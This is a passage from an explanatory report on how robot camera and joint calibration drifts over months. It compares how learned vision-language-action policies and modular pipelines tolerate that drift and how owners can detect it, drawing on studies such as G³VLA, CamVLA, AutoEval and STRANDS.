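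Jiang and colleagues suggest that a network may use the extra input as a shortcut, recognising each training camera by its exact line-of-sight values and memorising what to do for each one. Randomly cropping the images and these values together improved results, perhaps because each crop acts like a slightly different camera.

Jiang and colleagues gave their policies measured camera poses. *G3VLA* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested both measured and incorrect poses. Its system, G³VLA, adds calibrated viewing directions and the geometric relations between cameras to an existing VLA. The table gives average success on LIBERO.

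| Calibration supplied | Built on π0 | Built on π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the ordinary VLA) | 84.6% | 95.9% |
| Correct | 87.0% | 97.0% |
| Small errors, up to 1 cm and 1 degree | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Random values at run time only | 79.2% | 90.6% |
| Random values in training and at run time | 83.8% | 94.6% |

Small calibration errors reduced performance by less than half a point, so this kind of policy doesn't need perfect calibration. Random calibration values reduced the two versions' performance by 7.8 and 6.4 points, leaving both more than 5 points below the ordinary VLA. The network had learned to rely on the calibration and used it even when it was wrong. A mount that has sagged by 3 degrees would produce an error between those in the two tests, so the resulting loss is unknown.

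On these figures, if incorrect calibration values are random, supplying calibration to the π0 version helps only when the values are correct at least 69 percent of the time. The π0.5 version gains less from calibration, so its values must be correct 83 percent of the time. Random values are much worse than ordinary drift, and calibration helps more when the camera has moved. Across eight camera positions absent from training, G³VLA raised π0's success rate from 80.6 to 87.0 percent.

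Faults elsewhere in the robot can also make the calibration input wrong. In the real-robot tests by Peng and colleagues, one arm held the camera while the other did the work, and the software calculated the camera's position from the first arm's joint angles. A slipped joint in that arm would give the policy a false camera position even if the camera's mount were firm.

The project at Carnegie Mellon University aims to train policies to correct for wrong extrinsics themselves, using three-dimensional point clouds. According to the project, large datasets, including DROID, contain significant calibration errors or lack three-dimensional labels, so policies may learn the wrong geometry even from their training data.

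### Letting the robot estimate its own camera

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, remove the calibration input altogether. Their system, CamVLA, uses one image to predict both a motion in the camera's coordinates and the camera's pose relative to the robot. Ordinary code then converts the motion Δp_c into the robot's coordinates:

Δp_b = R · Δp_c

R is the rotation part of the estimated pose. The camera's position drops out because the command is a movement, not a destination.

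The researchers tested five household tasks on a real arm after moving the camera around the robot's base without recalibrating. None of the policies used a wrist camera. Each success rate is an average over 300 attempts.

| Camera moved by | π0 | π0 with CamVLA | CamVLA's rotation error | CamVLA's position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 63.3% | 79.0% | 2.5° | 1.4 cm |
| 5° | 53.3% | 68.0% | 4.7° | 2.1 cm |
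| 10° | 39.3% | 55.3% | 6.0° | 7.9 cm |
| 15° | 16.0% | 29.3% | 9.4° | 27.2 cm |

CamVLA did better than plain π0 at every camera angle, but much of its lead was already there with the camera in its usual place. After a 5-degree shift, CamVLA kept 86 percent of its nominal success rate and plain π0 kept 84 percent. The difference was larger with another VLA, GR00T N1.7, which kept 80 percent on its own and 90 percent with CamVLA. The evidence that CamVLA improves tolerance of small shifts is therefore mixed.

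At 15 degrees, the 27 cm position error doesn't matter because the position isn't used, but the 9.4-degree rotation error sends a 100 mm move about 16 mm off course. The policy has a chance to correct this when it receives the next image. In a separate simulation, adding 5 degrees of random rotation error reduced success only from 64.0 to 58.7 percent. That test drew a new error each time the policy planned, so some errors would cancel out. A consistently wrong estimate would push the arm the same way every time.

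CamVLA's estimate is explicit, but it is too inaccurate to serve as a drift alarm. With the camera in its usual place, the estimate was off by 2.5 degrees, which is more than the camera might sag in many months. Better task performance also doesn't guarantee a better estimate. When Li, Jiang and colleagues took the estimate from a deeper part of the network, success in simulation rose from 51.4 to 53.5 percent, but the rotation error grew from 1.4 to 3.7 degrees.

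Openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance software, estimates the camera's mounting angles relative to the car separately from the driving network. While the car travels straight and fast enough, the software measures the camera's direction of motion from its images and calculates the angles from that direction. It then warps each image to look as if it came from a camera with standard mounting angles and passes the result to the driving network, so the network can keep the same weights when the mount turns.

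For a camera that has only rotated, the warp moves each pixel x to a new place x′ given by

x′ ∝ K · R · K⁻¹ · x

where K describes the lens and R is the rotation to undo. The formula doesn't include distance, so a single image is enough. A robot arm could use the same correction for a twisted camera mount, but not for a camera that has slid sideways, where distance does matter.

An engineer can print openpilot's estimates of the camera's mounting angles, limit how fast they change and compare them with a separate measurement. But an error in these estimates affects every image that the driving network receives. If the yaw estimate is wrong by 1 degree, a point on the road 30 m ahead appears about half a metre to one side, even if the camera hasn't moved.

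For a robot arm with a policy like G³VLA, the marker check can provide that separate measurement. The check can detect a camera turn of about 0.1 degrees, while the policy lost less than half a point with errors of up to 1 degree, so regular checks leave plenty of time to recalibrate. Without them, the policy could do worse than one that never received a calibration.

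## Evidence from months of operation and what it means for long-lived systems

Most of the experiments so far introduced a fault and measured its effect within hours. Very few groups have left one system running untouched for months and tracked its performance, and one of the most careful of these studies is five years old.

### Five months of moving foam dice

*The Importance of A/B Testing in Robotics* (Bose and Kuang, 2021) describes two robots at Google that moved identical foam dice from one bin to another about 33,000 times over more than five months, using the same software and trained model throughout. Bose and Kuang compared the success rate in each earlier period with the rate in the last two weeks. If nothing important had changed, nearly every 95 percent confidence interval for the difference should have included zero, but only one did. The success rate was highest in weeks 13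 and 14 and lowest in weeks 9 and 10.

They then assigned the same trials to groups at random, which broke the link between each trial and its date but changed nothing else. Every interval now included zero, so the earlier differences depended on when the trials ran. Several other tasks gave similar results.

So performance changed over time, even on an easy task in a laboratory where researchers tried to hold everything constant, but it didn't decline steadily. The robots performed worst several weeks before they performed best, which wear alone can't explain, because worn parts don't recover by themselves. Bose and Kuang say that bumps, wear, lighting changes and the battery's charge, which affects motor torque, can all alter results. The experiment can't separate their effects, and the larger swings could still be masking a slow decline.

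The swings may also have been small. The 33,000 trials average roughly 3,000 per two-week period. If the robots succeeded 90 percent of the time, a difference of about 1.5 percentage points between two periods would be statistically significant, though few owners would notice it. Because nobody ran a modular pipeline on the same robots in the same weeks, the experiment can't show whether a pipeline would have fluctuated more or less.

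### Two months on a cheap arm

In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) built stations that test robot policies around the clock, using an arm that costs less than $3,500. A trained network judges whether each attempt succeeded, and another policy puts the objects back. Zhou and colleagues tested two VLAs and retested them two months later, after the stations had run for about 200 hours. Each policy made 50 attempts per task.

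| Task | OpenVLA, first test | OpenVLA, two months later | Open π0, first test | Open π0, two months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 39 | 40 | 30 | 29 |
| Close a drawer | 48 | 46 | 45 | 46 |
| Put an eggplant in a basket | 4 | 1 | 9 | 7 |

Together the policies succeeded in 175 of 300 attempts in the first test and 169 of 300 in the second, a fall of two percentage points. Chance could easily produce a difference of five points in either direction, so a loss of ten points is unlikely, but the result can't rule out a loss of five. Zhou and colleagues credit the stability to limits on how hard the joints may push and to pretraining that makes the policies tolerant of minor changes in the scene. But without measurements of the camera's pose and the joint zeros before and after, we can't tell whether the policies tolerated drift or very little drift occurred.

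The success rate also excludes attempts in which a motor failed. The arm's motors often fail after a hard contact, and the software then reboots them and repeats the attempt. If wear made the motors fail twice as often, testing would slow down but the success rate could stay the same. AutoEval's reports list motor resets separately, and an owner worried about wear should probably watch that number first.

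A faster kind of drift did appear in the scores. Zhou and colleagues ran Open π0 through nine consecutive evaluations on the drawer, for a total of 450 attempts in about 11 hours. The first seven evaluations agreed to within about 10 percent, but performance fell after roughly eight hours, which the researchers attribute to overheated motors. Overheating isn't visible in camera images, so this was a latent fault, and repeated observations didn't fully correct for it. The stations now rest for 20 minutes every six hours.

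Even with these precautions, the stations still need human help. During one 24-hour run of about 850 attempts, someone had to step in three times to reposition an object or the arm. Each intervention took about a minute, but Zhou and colleagues estimate that waiting for someone to arrive, half an hour by day or eight hours at night, would leave only about 19 useful hours. If such incidents happen randomly at this rate, the chance of a day without one is about 5 percent, and the chance of a week without one is practically zero.

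### Learned policies at work

Robots in factories and warehouses have run for longer, but most of the accounts come from the companies involved. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that its humanoids ran for more than 1,250 hours during an 11-month deployment and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts, to a tolerance of 5 mm. The targets were over 99 percent correct placement and no human interventions per shift, but Assembly Magazine points out that Figure did not share data on how well the robots met them. Figure says that the forearm was the most common hardware failure and that it built field-calibration tools to make performance consistent across robots. It evidently did not rely on visual feedback alone to correct for differences between them.

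In May 2026, Figure livestreamed several of its newer humanoids sorting packages with a learned policy. OODA Loop reports that together they sorted 88,000 packages in about 72 hours, and Noqta's *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting* (2026) gives the company's count after 200 hours as roughly 249,560. The pace didn't drop, averaging about 1,220 packages an hour over the first three days and 1,250 over the whole run. However, these counts don't show how many packages went to the wrong place, and eight days is short compared with the months in which a mount might sag.

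Physical Intelligence (2026) published customers' own accounts of their experience. Ultra, which packs online orders, reports a full shift at 96.4 percent autonomy, with a remote team intervening when needed. Weave, whose robots fold clothes in a laundromat, reports that adding its own recordings to the model's pretraining halved the number of interventions. Both companies adopted new models as they appeared, and Ultra feeds data from its interventions into later versions.

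Replacing deployed models with newly trained ones makes business sense and may counteract drift, because each new model learns from robots in their current condition. But it also means that nobody observes how a single policy ages. *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's claim that a VLA roughly halved the interventions its robots caused. *Data centers to factory floors* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Walden Robotics' machines have worked full production shifts since May and, according to the company, keep learning in use. When a better model lowers the intervention rate while wear raises it, the published figure shows only the net effect.

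Formal endurance tests are much shorter. *Habilis-β* (2026) evaluates its VLA by counting interventions during continuous operation, but describes a typical run of one hour. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cites 13 hours of continuous espresso making by a Physical Intelligence model. *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026) gives a second-hand account of a 24-hour trial in a Shanghai shop, in which four of six humanoids finished their shift. One of the others couldn't get around a full rubbish bin and walked out of the shop. A day-long trial can expose robots to unexpected obstacles, but it is usually too short for anything to wear out.

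Fleet totals also don't show how long a robot can run without adjustment. Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026) gives a combined total for many machines, which could have run untouched for a year or needed a technician's adjustments every week.

### Mobile robots that ran for weeks

The best long records for modular pipelines come from wheeled robots that drove around buildings in the 2010s. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) describes robots that patrolled offices and assisted in a care home. Over four deployments, the robots ran for a combined 104 days and covered 116 km in 43 runs, the longest of which lasted 28 days. A run ended when the system failed beyond recovery or needed unplanned help from an expert.

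In 2014, most failures came from the project's own software crashing or locking up. Better software made each run last longer, so the number of runs fell from 36 that year to 7 in 2015. Of those seven, one ended when a decorator switched the robot off, two because of bugs in the project's software, and four because of faults in other software or hardware. The 28-day run ended when the motors stopped responding to commands. Hawes and colleagues attribute none of the seven endings to stale calibration.

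One reason may be that the robots kept measuring the quantity most likely to drift. A wheeled robot's estimate of its position gets worse as it drives, so the software constantly compared laser readings with a map of the walls. It also reset the estimate whenever the robot docked to charge, since the dock's position was known, so errors could build up only between charges. A robot arm could get a similar check by touching a fixed pin several times a day. That would reveal a slipped joint, but it would reveal a turned camera only if the robot also checked where the pin appeared in the camera's image.

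Bystanders could help the robots during the 28 days without ending a run, because the help didn't require an expert. When a robot's bumper touched something, a hardware switch cut its drive, and the robot asked people nearby to push it clear. During the two deployments of 2015, the robots made 900 successful attempts to recover from navigation problems, about 14 per day, and 1,388 unsuccessful ones. One remedy, driving the motors faster when stuck on carpet, worked in only 16 of 263 attempts.

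Biswas and Veloso (2016), in *The 1,000-km Challenge*, report that four CoBot robots at Carnegie Mellon University travelled 1,006 km between 2011 and 2014, in 3,199 deployments that averaged 24 minutes. In more than 93 percent of the deployments, nobody had to correct the robot's estimate of its position. Over 80 percent of the corrections came within the first 500 m, largely because the operator had entered the wrong starting position. So the people who correct a pipeline's numbers can also get them wrong. Biswas and Veloso suspect that operators often found it hard to enter the right position even on the second try.

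The maps contained walls but not furniture, so moving a chair couldn't make them outdated. The robots caused some slow change themselves by following the same paths so exactly that they wore tracks into the carpets. But the pipeline also changed during the three years. In early 2014 the researchers replaced the method that estimated position, and the average distance between interventions rose from 4.8 to 8.1 km.

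A later guide robot had software to restart parts of its system that failed. *Sobi* (Stuede, Westermann and colleagues, 2021) reports 66.6 km of patrols over 16 days. None of these projects tested the precision that grasping requires. By one measure, the CoBots' average position error was 10 to 17 cm, depending on the floor, which is good enough to stop outside an office but about ten times the margin that a gripper often has. The records show that a pipeline can run for weeks when it keeps re-measuring what drifts, but they provide little evidence of how long an arm can rely on a camera calibration measured only once.

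### When no technician is near

NASA's Opportunity rover, which Hawes and colleagues mention as an example of long autonomy, operated on Mars for over ten years. Nobody could physically repair it, but engineers on Earth could study its data and send new instructions. A robot in a remote warehouse may be in the same position, while one in a private home may have neither on-site repair nor remote engineers. A robot with less help must do more for itself, starting with detecting drift before its tasks fail.

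*ROBOGATE* (2026), a method for validating robot policies, recommends tracking the success rate over the last 100 attempts, with a warning when it falls by 5 percent and a critical alarm at 10 percent. This suits either design, but it can detect drift only after the robot has failed at some tasks. It also produces false warnings. A robot with a steady 95 percent success rate will fail at least ten times in about one of every 35 batches of 100 attempts, which at 1,000 attempts a day means a false warning every three or four days.

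Measuring drift directly can reveal it earlier, using calibration residuals for a pipeline or reference photographs for an end-to-end policy. But none of the long records above shows an arm using either check to catch drift before it caused failures.

Testing a robot daily on a deliberately difficult object could give early warning of drift in both designs with little effort. In the earlier example, a gripper that opens 85 mm could still grasp a 60 mm object with the camera turned by up to about 1.2 degrees. A 75 mm object leaves only 5 mm on each side, so a pipeline relying on the same camera would start to miss it after about half a degree. When the robot begins to fail this test, its ordinary work may still be safe for some time. An end-to-end policy might fail at a different angle or not at all, but the test would still show whether it can grasp the object. For a failure to signal drift,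 the policy would have to grasp the object reliably at launch.

The two designs differ less in how they respond safely to a warning than the debate suggests, because the response usually sits in ordinary code around the system. The STRANDS robots backed away along their earlier path or asked for help. The CoBots emailed their developers when nobody responded to them. Whichever policy is running, AutoEval keeps its arm inside a fixed workspace, limits joint forces and messages an on-call operator after repeated failures. All three systems rely on a person if the simpler remedies fail. Stopping isn't always safe for an arm, because when a motor failed in AutoEval, the arm could drop onto the table.

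Self-correction is the hardest requirement, because a bad correction can do more harm than the drift. A robot that recalibrates itself every night and gets it wrong 1 percent of the time would make three or four bad corrections a year, and the chance of making none is under 3 percent. If an independent test caught 95 percent of the bad corrections before the robot used them, the chance of a harmful one during the year would fall to about 17 percent. The robot should also keep its last good values so it can restore them and stop work if the new ones fail the test.

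Modular pipelines have demonstrated more success at correcting drift, at least for position on a map. For weeks, the STRANDS robots corrected their position estimates at every docking, using a reference that didn't depend on those estimates. For learned policies, the nearest equivalent is openpilot's separate estimate of its camera's angles. Retraining from interventions can improve a policy, but people usually supply the interventions and check the result. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a dissertation, traces failures back to the demonstrations that influenced them, but an engineer still has to use that information to choose better data.

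A more capable supervisor doesn't necessarily solve this. Anthropic, an AI developer, tested general-purpose AI models as supervisors of a VLA. Newer models were better at recognising when a proposed action would fail, but the combined system did worse than the VLA alone, except on tasks the VLA couldn't do by itself. An unattended robot would therefore need a way to detect whether the VLA could do a task alone before letting the supervisor overrule it.

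### Why a launch score goes out of date

Developers measure success at launch with fresh pads, a new calibration and the camera positioned as it was in the training data. Their scores are therefore almost no help in predicting how much change a policy can tolerate. In LIBERO-RIG, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 scored almost the same on the unaltered rig, but a small shift of the base lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score far more.

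High success rates can also make a decline look smaller than it is. Roboticists interviewed for *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) put the reliability of some warehouse robots above 99 percent and possibly at 99.9 percent. At one pick every ten seconds, 99.9 percent means a failure about every 2.8 hours. If drift lowers reliability by one percentage point, to 98.9 percent, a failure occurs about every 15 minutes. A site with one attendant might cope with the first failure rate but not the second. *Physical AI* therefore recommends reporting uptime and interventions per operating hour for deployed robots.

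A periodic reference task would show whether performance has changed since launch. The robot would repeat the same task, perhaps once a week, with the same objects, starting positions and policy weights. If the score falls by more than chance would explain, either the robot or its surroundings must have changed. The foam dice served as such a task, but they also showed that scores can rise and fall for reasons nobody identifies.

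Bose and Kuang recommend a concurrent baseline, which means running an old policy alongside a new one and randomly assigning each attempt to one of them. Dim lighting or a slippery surface then affects both, so the difference between them measures the new policy fairly. The operators don't know which policy is running, so they can't favour one. But the same comparison can hide slow drift. If a worn gripper lowers both policies' success rates from 95 to 85 percent, the difference between them stays at zero.

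An owner who wants to measure drift should therefore keep the launch version of the policy and give it a small share of the attempts. The owner should track both its score over the months and the difference between its score and the current version's. A second robot, freshly calibrated and seldom used, would help find the cause. If the launch version gets worse on both robots, the surroundings have probably changed. If it gets worse only on the busy robot, the likely cause is wear or stale calibration.

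Reliably detecting a fall in success rate from 95 to 90 percent takes about 430 attempts on each robot. A robot that sorts a package every three seconds would need about 22 minutes. One that takes five minutes to fold a load of laundry would need about 36 hours of folding, so its owner would do better to check the camera and joints for drift directly.
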